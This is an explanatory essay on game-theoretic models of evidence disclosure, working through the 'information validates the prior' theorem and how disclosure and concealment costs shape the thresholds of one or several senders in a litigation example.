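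In the normal case, disclosure benefits the firm at the threshold most when the threshold is either very low or very high. If it is very low, silence implies that a firm's value is extremely low. If it is very high, disclosure implies that the value is extremely high. The benefit is smallest at a threshold in between, but it is still positive there. When the cost of disclosure is below this minimum benefit, the firm at any threshold wants to disclose, so the only equilibrium is full disclosure. This already happens when the cost and the standard deviation of the error are both as large as the standard deviation of firms' values.

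A cost above the minimum leads to two equilibria. A higher cost reduces disclosure in the equilibrium with the higher threshold, as usual, but increases it in the other. The firm at the threshold must gain more from disclosing to cover the higher cost. At low thresholds, it gains more only if silence looks even worse, which requires still fewer firms to be silent. With normally distributed values, the lower threshold can fall without limit as the cost rises.

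That last result holds only if values can be arbitrarily low. When values are bounded, as a judge's belief is, some positive costs still lead to full disclosure, but a high enough cost ends disclosure, and there may be only one equilibrium at intermediate costs. Firms also prefer the equilibrium with the higher threshold, because they pay the disclosure cost less often and investors value silent firms more highly. So the strangest prediction, that a higher cost can lead to more disclosure, seems less secure than the finding that noise can make everyone disclose when the cost is small.

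When disclosure is costless but firms may be uninformed, Bertomeu and colleagues find only one equilibrium, with partial disclosure, and more noise leads to more disclosure. When both frictions are present, at least three equilibria can coexist at intermediate costs if firms are rarely uninformed, but only one remains once firms are uninformed often enough.

The model without noise is probably the better guide to laboratory tests in court, which experts on both sides can read fairly accurately. Environmental ratings of companies, one of the paper's main applications, are different because critics complain that they are unreliable and expensive, yet many large firms buy them.

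### The disagreement at the threshold

If the judge reads disclosed evidence accurately, the plaintiff and the judge can disagree only when the plaintiff stays silent. At the threshold, where N(t) = t − c, the silent plaintiff's private belief exceeds the judge's by exactly c.

When disclosing costs 0.1 and p = 1/2, this plaintiff's private belief is 0.518, and the judge's belief after his silence would be 0.418. He thinks she would be too pessimistic about his case, but disclosing would cost him as much as he would gain. When hiding costs 0.1, his private belief is 0.318, and hers after his silence would again be 0.418. He accepts the penalty for hiding because silence makes his case look better than he believes it is. If neither choice costs anything, both beliefs are 0.414.

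Other silent plaintiffs may disagree with her in a different direction. Under the disclosure cost, a plaintiff whose private belief is 0.2 is glad that she believes 0.418. A small change in the value of silence would affect what the plaintiff at the threshold does, but not what this one does, because he is far from disclosing.

For a downward-biased sender such as Shell, the judge's belief after silence equals t + c. If disclosing costs 0.1, Shell discloses results that put its private belief below 0.482, and the judge's belief after silence is 0.582. At the threshold, Shell's private belief is lower than the judge's, the reverse of the earlier example, but Shell also wants her belief to be low. So whichever way the sender is biased, silence makes the marginal sender look worse than his evidence would when there is a disclosure cost, and better when there is a concealment cost.

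Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that people with the same prior cannot disagree if their opinions are common knowledge between them. The plaintiff and the judge have the same prior, but they can disagree because, as Kartik and colleagues point out, the plaintiff knows what the judge believes after his silence, while she does not know what he believes. Evidence from anyone else could therefore shift her belief in a direction that he, but not she, can predict on average.

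## How one person expects evidence to change another's belief

The silent plaintiff should expect other people's evidence to move the judge's belief towards his own. This follows from a theorem in *Information Validates the Prior* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2021) about any two people who disagree and update by Bayes' rule. Suppose Anne thinks the probability of state 1 is 0.3 and Bob thinks it is 0.6. Each knows what the other believes. They are about to see the result of a test, and they agree on how likely each result is in each state.

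Anne then expects the result to bring Bob's belief closer to 0.3 on average, though not past it. The more informative the test is, in Blackwell's sense, the closer to 0.3 she expects Bob's belief to end up. Bob expects the same test to bring Anne's belief closer to 0.6. Kartik and colleagues call the theorem "information validates the prior", or IVP, because each person expects evidence to move the other's belief toward their own prior.

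### Anne's forecast, step by step

Let the test have an accuracy of 0.65, so that it gives the right answer with probability 0.65 in either state. By Bayes' rule, Bob's belief after a positive result will be

(0.6 × 0.65) / (0.6 × 0.65 + 0.4 × 0.35) = 0.39 / 0.53 = 0.736,

and after a negative result it will be 0.21 / 0.47, or 0.447. Anne agrees with both figures, since she knows where Bob starts and how he updates. But she thinks a positive result is less likely than he does. She gives it a probability of

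0.3 × 0.65 + 0.7 × 0.35 = 0.44,

while he gives it 0.53. Her forecast of his belief is therefore

0.44 × 0.736 + 0.56 × 0.447 = 0.574.

With Bob's own probabilities, the same two beliefs average 0.6, as the averaging rule requires.

| Accuracy of the test | Bob's average belief, as Anne expects it | Anne's average belief, as Bob expects it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (worthless) | 0.600 | 0.300 |
| 0.65 | 0.574 | 0.323 |
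| 0.90 | 0.411 | 0.480 |
| 1.00 (reveals the state) | 0.300 | 0.600 |

A perfect test would move Bob's belief to either 1 or 0. Anne thinks the chance of 1 is 0.3, so she expects his belief after the test to be 0.3 on average, the same as her own. Bob likewise expects Anne's belief to match his on average. The textbook *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) notes that these forecasts are subjective and that only one of them can be correct. Anne's forecast is accurate if state 1 occurs in 30 per cent of such cases, and Bob's is accurate if it occurs in 60 per cent.

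Forecasts like these can affect behaviour. Kartik and colleagues cite a 2004 model by Yildiz in which bargainers put off an agreement because they hope to persuade each other.

### The proof for two states

Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, an earlier version of the work, gave a short proof for two states. Any result multiplies Anne's odds and Bob's odds by the same likelihood ratio. Bob's odds start at 3 to 2 and Anne's at 3 to 7, so his are 3.5 times hers, and they stay 3.5 times hers whatever the test shows. If Anne's belief after the test is x, Bob's must be

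T(x) = 3.5x / (3.5x + 1 − x).

For other priors, the ratio of Bob's prior odds to Anne's replaces 3.5.

This function is concave, so it gets flatter as x rises. If Anne's belief fell from 0.3 to 0.1, Bob's would fall from 0.6 to 0.28. If hers rose by the same amount, to 0.5, his would rise only to 0.78. Anne expects her own belief to average 0.3 after any test, so her possible rises and falls cancel out. Bob's falls outweigh his rises, so she expects his belief to drop. This is Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a concave function is at most the function's value at the average. Bob's average cannot drop below 0.3, because his odds, and therefore his belief, are always higher than Anne's.

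A better test lowers Bob's average further. Someone could turn the 0.90 test into the 0.65 test by reversing each result with probability 5/16. After a positive result from this degraded test, Anne's belief is 0.443. If she then learned the original result, her belief would move to 0.794 or 0.045. Weighted by how likely she thinks each is, these two beliefs again average 0.443. The better test therefore spreads out each belief that the worse test would give her without changing its average. By Jensen's inequality, every such spread lowers the average of T.

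If Anne has the higher prior, T is convex instead, and she expects Bob's belief to rise. If the priors are equal, T is a straight line and the theorem reduces to the averaging rule.

Bob's odds remain 3.5 times Anne's after any evidence short of proof. Only the difference between their probabilities shrinks, because a factor of 3.5 in the odds barely changes the probability when both people are nearly certain. IVP is therefore a result about average probabilities, which are what a sender with linear payoffs cares about.

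Even when beliefs are measured in probabilities, a particular result can widen the gap between two people. Suppose Anne starts at 0.5 and Bob at 0.1, and the test is 80% accurate. A positive result moves them to 0.8 and 0.31, which widens the gap from 0.4 to 0.49. A negative result moves them to 0.2 and 0.03, which narrows it to 0.17. Anne thinks the two results are equally likely, so she expects an average gap of 0.33. Bob thinks a positive result is unlikely, so he expects 0.26. Kartik and colleagues show that both people always expect better evidence to reduce the gap by more, even though each expects the change to come from the other's belief.

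### The link with Turing and Good

With two states, IVP is equivalent to an older result about how beliefs move towards the truth. In *A List of Properties of Bayes-Turing Factors* (1965), the statistician Good credited Turing with a theorem about the weight of evidence, Good's term for the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. On average, relevant evidence has positive weight in favour of a true hypothesis. Good took this to show that looking at new evidence is never wrong in expectation if looking costs nothing.

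Francetich and Kreps (2014) explain in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average* that if a state is true, a person who doesn't know this will on average give it at least as high a probability after seeing evidence as before. In their example, Alice thinks there is a 0.1 chance that a die is loaded to show five spots one time in five, instead of one in six. If it is loaded, a single throw still has a four in five chance of misleading her by showing another number, which lowers her belief to 0.096. A five raises it to 0.118, so her belief after one throw averages 0.1006, slightly above where she began. Francetich and Kreps asked many economists and statisticians about this result, and none was surprised by it, though none claimed to have known it.

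Hart and Rinott (2020) later strengthened the result from averages to whole distributions in *Posterior Probabilities*. For any level of belief in the true state, the chance that evidence will bring a person to that level or higher is at least as great given the true state as in the person's own estimate. For example, Alice puts the chance of a five at 17 per cent, but it is 20 per cent if the die is loaded.

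The 0.65 test shows the connection with Anne and Bob. Bob's belief will average 0.635 if the state is 1 and 0.548 if it is 0. Both averages are nearer the truth than his prior of 0.6. Weighting them by his own probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 gives 0.6, the same as his prior. Anne gives more weight to state 0, so she expects Bob's belief to average only 0.574.

The difference between Bob's two averages, about 0.087, is also the fraction of the gap between his prior and Anne's that she expects the test to close. For the 0.90 test, the fraction is 0.63. The fraction depends on the test and on Bob's prior, but not on Anne's. If her prior were 0.1 instead of 0.3, she would expect the 0.90 test to move his belief further, but still 63 per cent of the way to her prior.

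### More than two states

Now suppose the state is a sum of money, such as the damage an explosion caused, and Anne and Bob each estimate it. In one standard case, a person's new estimate is a weighted average of the old estimate and the test result, which errs equally in both directions. Suppose Anne's estimate is $3 million, Bob's is $6 million, and the result gets a weight of one quarter. Anne expects the result to average $3 million, so she expects Bob's new estimate to average $5.25 million. A more precise result would get more weight, so she would expect it to bring Bob's estimate closer to hers.

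In general, the theorem needs two conditions, which always hold when there are only two states. First, Bob's prior must be higher than Anne's in the sense that the ratio of his probability to hers never falls as the damage rises. Economists call such priors likelihood-ratio ordered. Second, the test must have the monotone likelihood-ratio property, meaning that its results can be ranked so that greater damage always makes a higher result more likely relative to a lower one.

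Kartik and colleagues give an example in which the test does not meet the condition. Suppose the damage is 0, 1 or 2 million dollars. Anne gives these amounts probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0, for an estimate of 0.1 million, while Bob gives them 0, 0.2 and 0.8, for an estimate of 1.8 million. The test reveals only whether the damage is exactly 1 million. Anne is 90 per cent sure that it is not. If the test confirms this, she will conclude that there was no damage, but Bob, who has ruled that out, will conclude that the damage was 2 million. She therefore expects his estimate to average 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9 million, which is further from hers than before. The zero probabilities simplify the arithmetic, but Anne would still expect Bob's estimate to move away from hers if they were small and positive.

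In the other example, the test is well behaved but the priors are not. The damage is 0, 1 or 8 million. Anne and Bob each give 8 million a probability of one third. Anne puts the remaining two thirds on 1 million and Bob puts it on 0, so their estimates are 3.33 and 2.67 million. The highest test result is certain if the damage is 8 million, and has a probability of one half if it is 1 million and one quarter if it is 0. Bob therefore considers the highest result four times as likely with damage of 8 million as without it, and would raise his estimate to 5.33 million on seeing it. Anne considers it only twice as likely, so she thinks he would overreact. She gives the highest result a probability of two thirds. Any other result would rule out 8 million and take Bob's estimate to 0, so she expects the test to move his estimate, on average, past her own 3.33 million to 3.56 million.

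The parts of the theorem need different conditions. Bob's expected estimate stops short of Anne's for any test if the priors are likelihood-ratio ordered. It moves towards hers under a weaker ordering of the priors, but then the test must have the monotone property. For a better test to move him further, the priors must be likelihood-ratio ordered and the better test must have the monotone property, though the worse one need not.

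The two-state proof fails here because the function that links the two people's beliefs is no longer concave or convex. Kartik and colleagues instead suppose that Bob has seen the worse test and is about to see the better one. He expects the better test to leave his estimate unchanged on average. Anne, who believes the damage is smaller, thinks low results are more likely than he does, so she expects his estimate to fall further.

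### Disagreement in a game with a common prior

Anne and Bob have different priors. *How People Think Others Update Beliefs* (Agranov and Detkova, 2026) describes the theorem as treating these priors as dogmatic, meaning that Anne does not revise hers on learning that Bob's is different. In the paper's experiment, people expected evidence to bring others closer to their own view, but the accuracy of the evidence made little difference to how far they expected others to move. It is less obvious how the theorem applies to litigants and a judge who all begin with the same prior.

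But private evidence can make Shell's and the judge's beliefs differ before the plaintiffs' evidence arrives. When Shell hides its positive result, its private belief of 0.9 and the judge's belief of 0.8 serve as the two priors. Shell can reasonably stay at 0.9 because it learns nothing from the judge's belief.

Suppose the plaintiffs are about to show her the result of an independent test with an accuracy of 0.90. A positive result would raise her belief to 0.973, and a negative one would lower it to 0.308. Shell thinks the chance of a positive result is 0.82, so it expects her belief to average 0.853 after the test. She thinks the chance is 0.74, so she expects no change on average.

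Unlike Anne and Bob, Shell and the judge can both be right. When Shell is silent, it has hidden a positive result two times in three, and in those cases the judge's belief will indeed average 0.853. One time in three, Shell has no result and still holds the prior of 0.6, and the judge's belief will average 0.694. Averaged over all the times Shell is silent, her belief is 0.8, as she expects.

The theorem also requires Shell and the judge to agree on how likely the plaintiffs' evidence is in each state. They agree if the two sides' tests are independent given the state, because Shell's own result then affects its forecast of the plaintiffs' evidence only through its belief about fault. If the plaintiffs held a copy of Shell's report, Shell would already know what it showed, and the theorem would not apply.

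The plaintiffs can withhold results, but in equilibrium Shell and the judge both know which ones they would disclose, so they agree on how to interpret silence as well as reports. Kartik and colleagues therefore treat the other side's message as a test whose accuracy depends on that side's disclosure threshold. The more the plaintiffs disclose, the further Shell expects the judge's belief to move towards its own private belief.

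## Two senders with separate evidence: substitutes or complements

The uniform example now has two plaintiffs, Paul and Ray. Both want the judge to believe as strongly as possible that Shell was at fault. Each has hired his own laboratory and has a result with probability 1/2. As before, an informed plaintiff's private belief is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. They decide at the same time whether to show their results, and neither knows what the other has.

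### One message at a time

The laboratories' errors are independent given the truth, so the judge can multiply likelihood ratios. Suppose both plaintiffs show results above 0.414 and hide lower ones, as a lone plaintiff does when neither choice costs anything. Each plaintiff's silence then has a likelihood ratio of 0.707. If the judge starts at even odds, Paul's silence lowers her belief to 0.414. If Ray is silent too, her odds fall to 0.5 and her belief to 1/3. If Ray instead shows a result of 0.8, which has a likelihood ratio of 4, her odds rise to 2.83 and her belief to 0.739. Paul's silence multiplies her odds by 0.707 whatever Ray does, which would not be true if both men held copies of the same report.

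Paul can therefore work out the effect of his own message before considering Ray's. If he shows s, he expects the judge's final belief to average s however much Ray discloses, so showing s is worth s − c to him, as it was when he was the only sender.

So Ray can affect Paul only through the value of silence. After Paul's silence the judge believes N while Paul believes s, and by IVP he expects Ray's message to move her belief part of the way from N to s. Write k for the fraction of the gap that he expects it to close. As with Anne and Bob, this fraction depends on the evidence and on the belief that is going to move, but not on the belief of the person making the forecast. Silence is then worth

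N + k(s − N),

less any penalty for hiding. When s rises by one point, the value of silence rises by k points and the value of disclosing by a full point. Ray's message cannot reveal the state for certain, so k is less than 1, and Paul still discloses above a cut-off. At his threshold t the two choices are equally good, which means that N + k(t − N) = t − c, or

t − N(t) = c / (1 − k).

When Paul was alone, k was 0 and the right-hand side was c. Ray's presence has the same effect on Paul's behaviour as dividing his message cost by 1 − k. A cost of zero stays zero, and a disclosure cost or a concealment cost gets larger. Kartik and colleagues prove the three corresponding results directly from IVP, for any distribution of private beliefs.

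### What the marginal sender expects

When there is no net cost, Paul's threshold is the private belief that equals N. At that point he and the judge agree, so there is no gap for Ray's message to close, and the threshold stays at 0.414. More simply, whatever Ray's message is, the judge ends up with a higher belief if she had a higher one before hearing it. Paul should therefore send whichever message leaves her with the higher belief before she turns to Ray, the same comparison he made when he was alone. Ray's evidence informs the judge without changing what Paul shows her.

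Now suppose hiding carries a penalty of 0.1. A lone plaintiff at the threshold of 0.318 is indifferent between disclosing and hiding, because the judge's higher belief after his silence, 0.418, just offsets the penalty. Xu and Suen (2012), in *Investment in Concealable Information*, explain how a second sender changes this. Paul knows his result is poor, while the judge only suspects it, so he considers bad news from Ray more likely than she does. If Ray used the same threshold, Paul would expect Ray's message to lower her belief from 0.418 to about 0.406 on average. Hiding would then be worth 0.306 after the penalty, against 0.318 for disclosing, so Paul discloses. The more Ray discloses, the further Paul expects her belief to fall and the less he hides, so their disclosures are strategic complements.

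When disclosing costs 0.1 and Paul is the only sender, he is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent if his result puts him at 0.518. At that point, he thinks the judge's belief after his silence, 0.418, is too low. With Ray also in court, Paul expects that belief to rise without disclosing anything himself. If Ray's threshold is also 0.518, Paul's silence is worth 0.429 on average, while disclosing is still worth 0.418 after the cost. Paul therefore conceals his result, and he would have even more reason to do so if Ray disclosed more, so their disclosures are strategic substitutes.

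### A curve that rotates

Kartik and colleagues graph these results. The horizontal axis shows a possible threshold for Paul, and the vertical axis shows the judge's belief after his silence if she expects him to use that threshold. Without Ray, the curve is N(t), which is lowest where it meets the diagonal (at 0.414 in the uniform example). The equilibrium is where this curve crosses the line t − c, which is above the diagonal when hiding is costly and below it when disclosing is costly.

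To include Ray, we replace N(t) at each threshold t with the final belief that a plaintiff at that threshold expects the judge to hold, which is always nearer to the diagonal. The curve comes down to the left of 0.414, where it was above the diagonal, and comes up to the right, where it was below. It seems to rotate around the point where it meets the diagonal, so it crosses the upper line at a lower threshold than before and the lower line at a higher one. If Ray discloses more, the curve rotates further.

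In the limit, Ray's message would reveal whether Shell was at fault. As with the perfect test for Anne and Bob, Paul would then expect the judge's final belief to average s even if he said nothing, so the curve would lie on the diagonal. At every private belief, silence would be worth s and disclosure s − c. Paul would therefore never disclose if c were positive and never hide anything if c were negative. No sender in the model can be this informative, but a very good outside source can come close.

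### The uniform example with two senders

In the uniform example, both plaintiffs use the same threshold in equilibrium, which is about 0.531 when disclosing costs 0.1. To check this, suppose that both use it and that Paul's private belief is exactly 0.531.

If Paul is silent, the judge's belief before she turns to Ray is 0.419. Ray is silent with probability 0.641 if Shell was at fault and 0.890 if not. Paul gives fault a probability of 0.531, so he puts the chance that Ray is silent at 0.758, and after two silences the judge's belief is 0.3416. With the remaining probability of 0.242, Ray shows a result above 0.531. The judge's belief then depends on the result, and Paul expects it to average 0.712. The value of his silence is therefore

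0.758 × 0.3416 + 0.242 × 0.712 = 0.431,

which is what he gets from disclosing, 0.531 − 0.1.

The judge would do the same calculation with different weights. Her belief in fault after Paul's silence is only 0.419, so she puts the probability of Ray's silence at 0.786, and her average is again 0.419. Paul's forecast is about 0.012 higher. His threshold was 0.518 when he was the only sender, so Ray's presence raises it by 0.013.

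The effect is small because Ray is a poor source. He has a result only half the time, he shows fewer than half of the results he has, and many of those are far from conclusive. His message closes only about 11 per cent of the gap between Paul and the judge. Better sources affect Paul's threshold much more.

| What else the judge will learn | Hiding costs 0.1 | No cost | Disclosing costs 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
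| Nothing | 0.318 | 0.414 | 0.518 |
| Ray's message | 0.306 | 0.414 | 0.531 |
| The message of an equally informed opponent | 0.308 | 0.414 | 0.529 |
| A public test with an accuracy of 0.90 | 0.165 | 0.414 | 0.716 |
| A public test with an accuracy of 0.95 | 0 | 0.414 | 1 |

In the last two rows, the other source is a test rather than a strategic sender. The test is independent of Paul's, and the judge will see its result whatever Paul does, but his reasoning is unchanged. With an accuracy of 0.95, the test closes at least four fifths of the gap, so a cost of 0.1 affects Paul as much as a cost of more than 0.5 would without the test. He therefore shows everything if hiding is costly and nothing if disclosing is costly, not even a result that leaves him certain of Shell's fault.

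### Allies and opponents

An opponent changes Paul's threshold in the same direction as an ally does. Suppose the second sender is Shell, which also has a result half the time and discloses only results that favour it. At a disclosure cost of 0.1, Paul's threshold is 0.529 with Shell and 0.531 with Ray. At a concealment cost, it is 0.308 with Shell and 0.306 with Ray.

This is because IVP applies to any informative message, whoever sends it. With the disclosure cost, the marginal Paul is more confident of Shell's fault than the judge is after his silence, so he thinks Shell is less likely to have a favourable result to show. He puts the chance that Shell discloses at 0.23, compared with the judge's 0.26. Shell's silence counts against it, and Paul thinks that silence is more likely than the judge does.

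The same holds for Shell. When disclosing is costly, silence makes the marginal Shell look worse than its evidence would. It therefore also expects the other side's messages to improve the judge's view of it, which makes silence more attractive.

This is one reason not to confuse the result with free-riding. In free-riding, several people value the same thing, such as a well-informed judge, and each hopes that somebody else will provide it. Paul instead wants the judge to believe that Shell was at fault. When disclosing is costly, Shell's presence makes him disclose less, even though Shell will never show a result that helps him. Free-riding also cannot explain the complementary case. Someone who wanted the judge informed and found it costly to hide evidence would disclose everything from the start, so nobody else's disclosures could make him disclose more.

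A second possible explanation, that Paul's message matters less once the judge has other evidence, doesn't apply here. Our judge's belief can take any value, so Paul's message nearly always affects it. Xu and Suen contrast their model with one by Bourjade and Jullien in which a second sender does make a message matter less. In that model the decision maker has only two actions, so hiding evidence may fail to change the action when another sender is present, and the sender then gains nothing by hiding it.

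I think the explanation nevertheless has something to it.

Dividing the cost by 1 − k has the same effect on Paul as multiplying his stakes by 1 − k, so he acts as if he cared less about the judge's belief. His influence shrinks only in his own forecast, and only because his silence groups him with plaintiffs whose evidence differs from his. Ray's evidence does not dilute Paul's, since by the judge's probabilities, Paul's choice between silence and disclosure still moves her average final belief from N to s, with or without Ray. Xu and Suen likewise write that the smaller influence is "not just a statistical property" of having several signals.

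Their 2012 paper contains the half of the result that concerns concealment costs, for both allied and opposed senders. Kartik and colleagues gave the full result in an August 2019 working paper, which also included the short proof of IVP. The version they published in 2021 instead applies the theorem to voluntary testing and costly signalling, and the disclosure game became a separate paper.

### Best responses and equilibrium

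So far we have mostly held Ray's threshold fixed. Paul's best response to a given threshold of Ray's is the threshold Paul would use if Ray followed his mechanically and the judge knew it. When disclosing costs 0.1, Paul's best response rises from 0.518 if Ray never discloses to 0.539 if Ray shows every result he has. When hiding costs 0.1, it falls from 0.318 to 0.300 over the same range.

Most of that change happens when Ray's threshold is very high or very low. Between about 0.3 and 0.5, it hardly matters what Ray does, because the judge learns about as much from a result near 0.41 as from Ray's silence. Since Paul's best response changes so little, there is only one equilibrium here at each of these costs.

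At least one equilibrium always exists. With a concealment cost, suppose that both senders start by hiding everything. Each then wants to lower his threshold, and each reduction gives the other a reason to lower his own again. Thresholds cannot fall below the lowest possible private belief, so the process settles at an equilibrium. Kartik and colleagues use Tarski's fixed-point theorem, which covers best responses that jump as well as those that change smoothly. With a disclosure cost, the same argument works if we track Paul's threshold and the amount Ray discloses, because when either rises, the other rises too.

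There may be several equilibria, and how they compare depends on whether disclosing or concealing is costly. When concealing is costly, a lone sender has only one equilibrium, but two senders can have more, since each may disclose a lot because the other does, or little because the other does little. One equilibrium then has the highest thresholds for both senders, and another has the lowest for both. When disclosing is costly, Paul discloses the least he does in any equilibrium in the same one where Ray discloses the most, and another equilibrium reverses their roles. Each sender prefers the equilibrium in which the other discloses most, because he then pays the disclosure cost less often.

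### When one sender is better informed

Suppose Ray becomes more likely to have a result. The judge grows more suspicious of his silence, so Ray discloses more, as a lone sender would. His message becomes more informative because he has evidence more often and shows more of what he has. Paul's response depends on the cost. The table gives both thresholds when Ray's chance of having a result rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and Paul's stays at 0.5.

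| | Ray's threshold | Paul's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding costs 0.1 | 0.306 to 0.207 | 0.306 to 0.292 |
| No cost | 0.414 to 0.309 | 0.414 to 0.414 |
| Disclosing costs 0.1 | 0.531 to 0.434 | 0.531 to 0.547 |

When hiding is costly, both men disclose more, and each one's extra disclosure encourages the other. When disclosing is costly, Ray discloses more and Paul less, and Paul's reduced disclosure gives Ray a further reason to disclose. Kartik and colleagues prove that the thresholds never move in the opposite directions in the extreme equilibria. They add that the same is true of any stable equilibrium, meaning one that senders would return to if they kept adjusting to each other's behaviour. In an unstable equilibrium, the thresholds can move the other way.

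A lone sender is the special case in which the other sender never has evidence. It follows that two senders each disclose at least as much as they would alone when hiding is costly. When disclosing is costly, neither discloses more than he would in his most forthcoming equilibrium alone. (A change in the cost itself is harder to follow, because it affects both senders directly.)

### When senders must pay for evidence

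The analysis so far takes each sender's chance of having evidence as given, but Xu and Suen let the sender choose it. Their sender decides how hard to look in a costly investigation that may turn up good news, bad news or nothing. The judge cannot see how hard he looked, and he faces a penalty if he hides what he finds.

A second sender makes looking for evidence less worthwhile. Suppose that hiding costs 0.1 and Paul has no result. His private belief is still 0.5, above the judge's belief after his silence, so he expects Ray's message to help him. Silence is worth 0.418 to Paul when he is alone and 0.428 when Ray is there. If Paul is hiding a bad result, he expects Ray's message to hurt him. Ray's presence therefore makes having no evidence more attractive and having bad evidence less attractive, without changing the value of good evidence. In the uniform example, the average gain from having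 a result, before subtracting the cost of the test, falls from 0.133 to 0.114. When disclosing is costly instead of hiding, the gain falls from 0.116 to 0.098.

Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017) show in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* that experts' decisions to acquire information are strategic substitutes when their payoffs are linear in the decision maker's belief, even if the experts want opposite things. This can undo the complementarity in disclosure. If the judge expects Paul to look less hard because Ray is looking too, she is less suspicious when Paul shows nothing, which makes hiding a bad result more attractive. Xu and Suen find that this feedback can outweigh the direct effect, making a sender who faces a competitor hide bad evidence more often than he would alone, even though hiding is costly.

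## When another source helps or harms the decision maker

When disclosing is costly, Paul shows less because Ray or Shell is also in court. But the judge can also hear from a second party, so she may still learn more overall.

### Why economists expect competition to help

In most models of rival informants, having more of them helps the decision maker. In 1999 Dewatripont and Tirole studied evidence that is costly to gather, and found that hiring two advocates with opposed interests is more effective than hiring one unbiased investigator. Krishna and Morgan's 2001 model belongs to a large literature on cheap talk by several experts. Most of this work concerns the conditions under which the decision maker can learn everything even though the experts' interests conflict.

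Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, gave a more general argument. Their senders start with no private information. Each chooses an experiment, which can be of any kind and costs nothing, and the decision maker sees all the results. A sender can add to what the others reveal but cannot remove any of it. An outcome is therefore not an equilibrium if any sender would prefer the decision maker to know more, because that sender would supply the extra information himself. As a result, adding senders, stopping them from colluding, or making their interests less aligned never makes the set of equilibrium outcomes less informative.

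*Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (2016) extends the result to senders who see their own results privately and then send verifiable messages. But Blackwell's ranking cannot always compare the outcomes with more and with less competition, and in those cases senders can fail to coordinate and leave the decision maker worse off.

Paul differs from these senders in that he cannot design his own evidence, may have none, and may find it costly to show. The first two differences alone do not make Ray's presence harmful to the judge. When neither disclosing nor hiding has a net cost, Paul's threshold is the same with or without Ray, so anything Ray shows only helps the judge. When hiding is costly, Ray's presence also leads Paul to disclose more, which helps her further. Kartik and colleagues show that both conclusions hold for any number of senders.

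When disclosing is costly, Ray's message still helps the judge directly, but Paul shows her less than he would have without Ray. Either effect can be larger.

### An opponent who makes the judge worse off

Kartik and colleagues give an example in which the loss is larger, even though the two senders want opposite things. In terms of the Shell case, the prior is 1/2, and Paul has a test result with probability 0.8. The test has four possible results, each labelled here by the private belief it leads to.

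| Private belief | Probability if Shell was at fault | Probability if not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0 |

The judge's loss is the squared error of her choice. If her belief is β, the loss averages β(1 − β), which is 0.25 when she has no evidence. Disclosing costs 0.36.

When Paul is the only source, he hides a result of 0 or 0.3, because paying 0.36 to show either would leave him with a negative payoff. If the judge expects him to show 0.7 and 1, he is silent with probability 0.368 when Shell was at fault and 0.832 when it was not, so after silence she believes Shell was at fault with probability 0.307. Showing 0.7 is worth 0.7 − 0.36 = 0.34 to Paul, slightly more than the 0.307 he gets from silence, so he shows it. The judge hears nothing 60 per cent of the time, sees a 0.7 in 28 per cent of cases and gets proof of fault in the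 other 12 per cent. Her average loss is 0.1864.

Suppose Shell also has a laboratory, with the same chance of having a result and the same cost as Paul. Shell discloses only a result that clears it completely, which lowers the judge's belief to 0. If Paul holds a 0.7, he puts the chance of this at 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.072. If both stay silent, the judge's belief is 0.368, up from 0.307 when only Paul could disclose. Paul's silence is now worth 0.928 × 0.3679 = 0.3414, slightly more than disclosure, which is still worth 0.34.

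So Paul stops showing 0.7. Once the judge expects this, she judges his silence less harshly, and staying silent is worth 0.464 to him, well above what he would get by disclosing. Shell's position is symmetric, so it hides a 0.3 that it would show if it were the only sender. The judge now gets conclusive proof from one of them in 24 per cent of cases. In the rest her belief is 1/2, so her average loss across all cases is 0.76 × 0.25 = 0.19.

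If Paul had kept showing 0.7, Shell's proofs of innocence would have reduced her loss to 0.164. His reaction raises her loss by more than Shell's evidence lowers it. Adding a second sender on the same side can also raise the loss. With the parameters Kartik and colleagues give for such a case (a middle result of 0.8 instead of 0.7, evidence 40 per cent of the time and a cost of 0.385), a second ally raises the judge's loss from 0.216 to 0.218.

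The senders spend less in total when both are in court. Paul on his own pays the cost in 40 per cent of cases, an average of 0.144. When both are present, each pays in only 12 per cent of cases, and their combined average is 0.086. But the judge is worse informed, and the model provides no way to weigh that loss against the senders' savings.

### When a higher cost helps

Raising the cost from 0.36 to 0.38 can undo the damage. Suppose the judge expects Shell to show nothing and Paul to show 0.7 and 1. If Shell has proof of its innocence and keeps quiet, there is a 0.168 chance that Paul holds a misleading 0.7 and shows it. Otherwise he is silent and the judge's belief is 0.307. Shell therefore expects the judge's belief to average 0.373. Showing its proof would lower that belief to 0 but cost 0.38, so Shell withholds even conclusive proof. Because Shell shows nothing, Paul faces the same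 choice as a lone sender. Showing 0.7 gives him 0.32 after the cost, more than the 0.307 from silence, so he shows it.

| Who is in court | Cost | Paul shows | Shell shows | Judge's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul alone | 0.36 | 0.7 and 1 | | 0.1864 |
| Both | 0.36 | 1 | 0 | 0.1900 |
| Both, better equilibrium | 0.38 | 0.7 and 1 | nothing | 0.1864 |
| Both, worse equilibrium | 0.38 | 1 | 0 | 0.1900 |
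| Both | 0.60 | nothing | nothing | 0.2500 |

The middle rows also imply that a reform that lowers the cost of disclosure could leave the judge worse informed, because the better outcome is possible only at the higher cost. The reform may do no harm, since the outcome with a loss of 0.19 is an equilibrium at the higher cost too.

A better-informed opponent can also harm the judge. If Shell has a result with probability 0.7 and the cost is 0.36, there is an equilibrium in which Paul still shows a 0.7 result and Shell shows its proofs of innocence. The judge's loss is then 0.168, lower than with Paul alone. When Shell's probability rises to 0.8, Paul stops showing the 0.7 result and the judge's loss increases to 0.19.

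### How much weight the example can bear

The example proves that harm is possible, but it depends on a narrow margin. Paul prefers silence by 0.0014 at the point where he stops disclosing, and a large share of his results fall exactly at that point.

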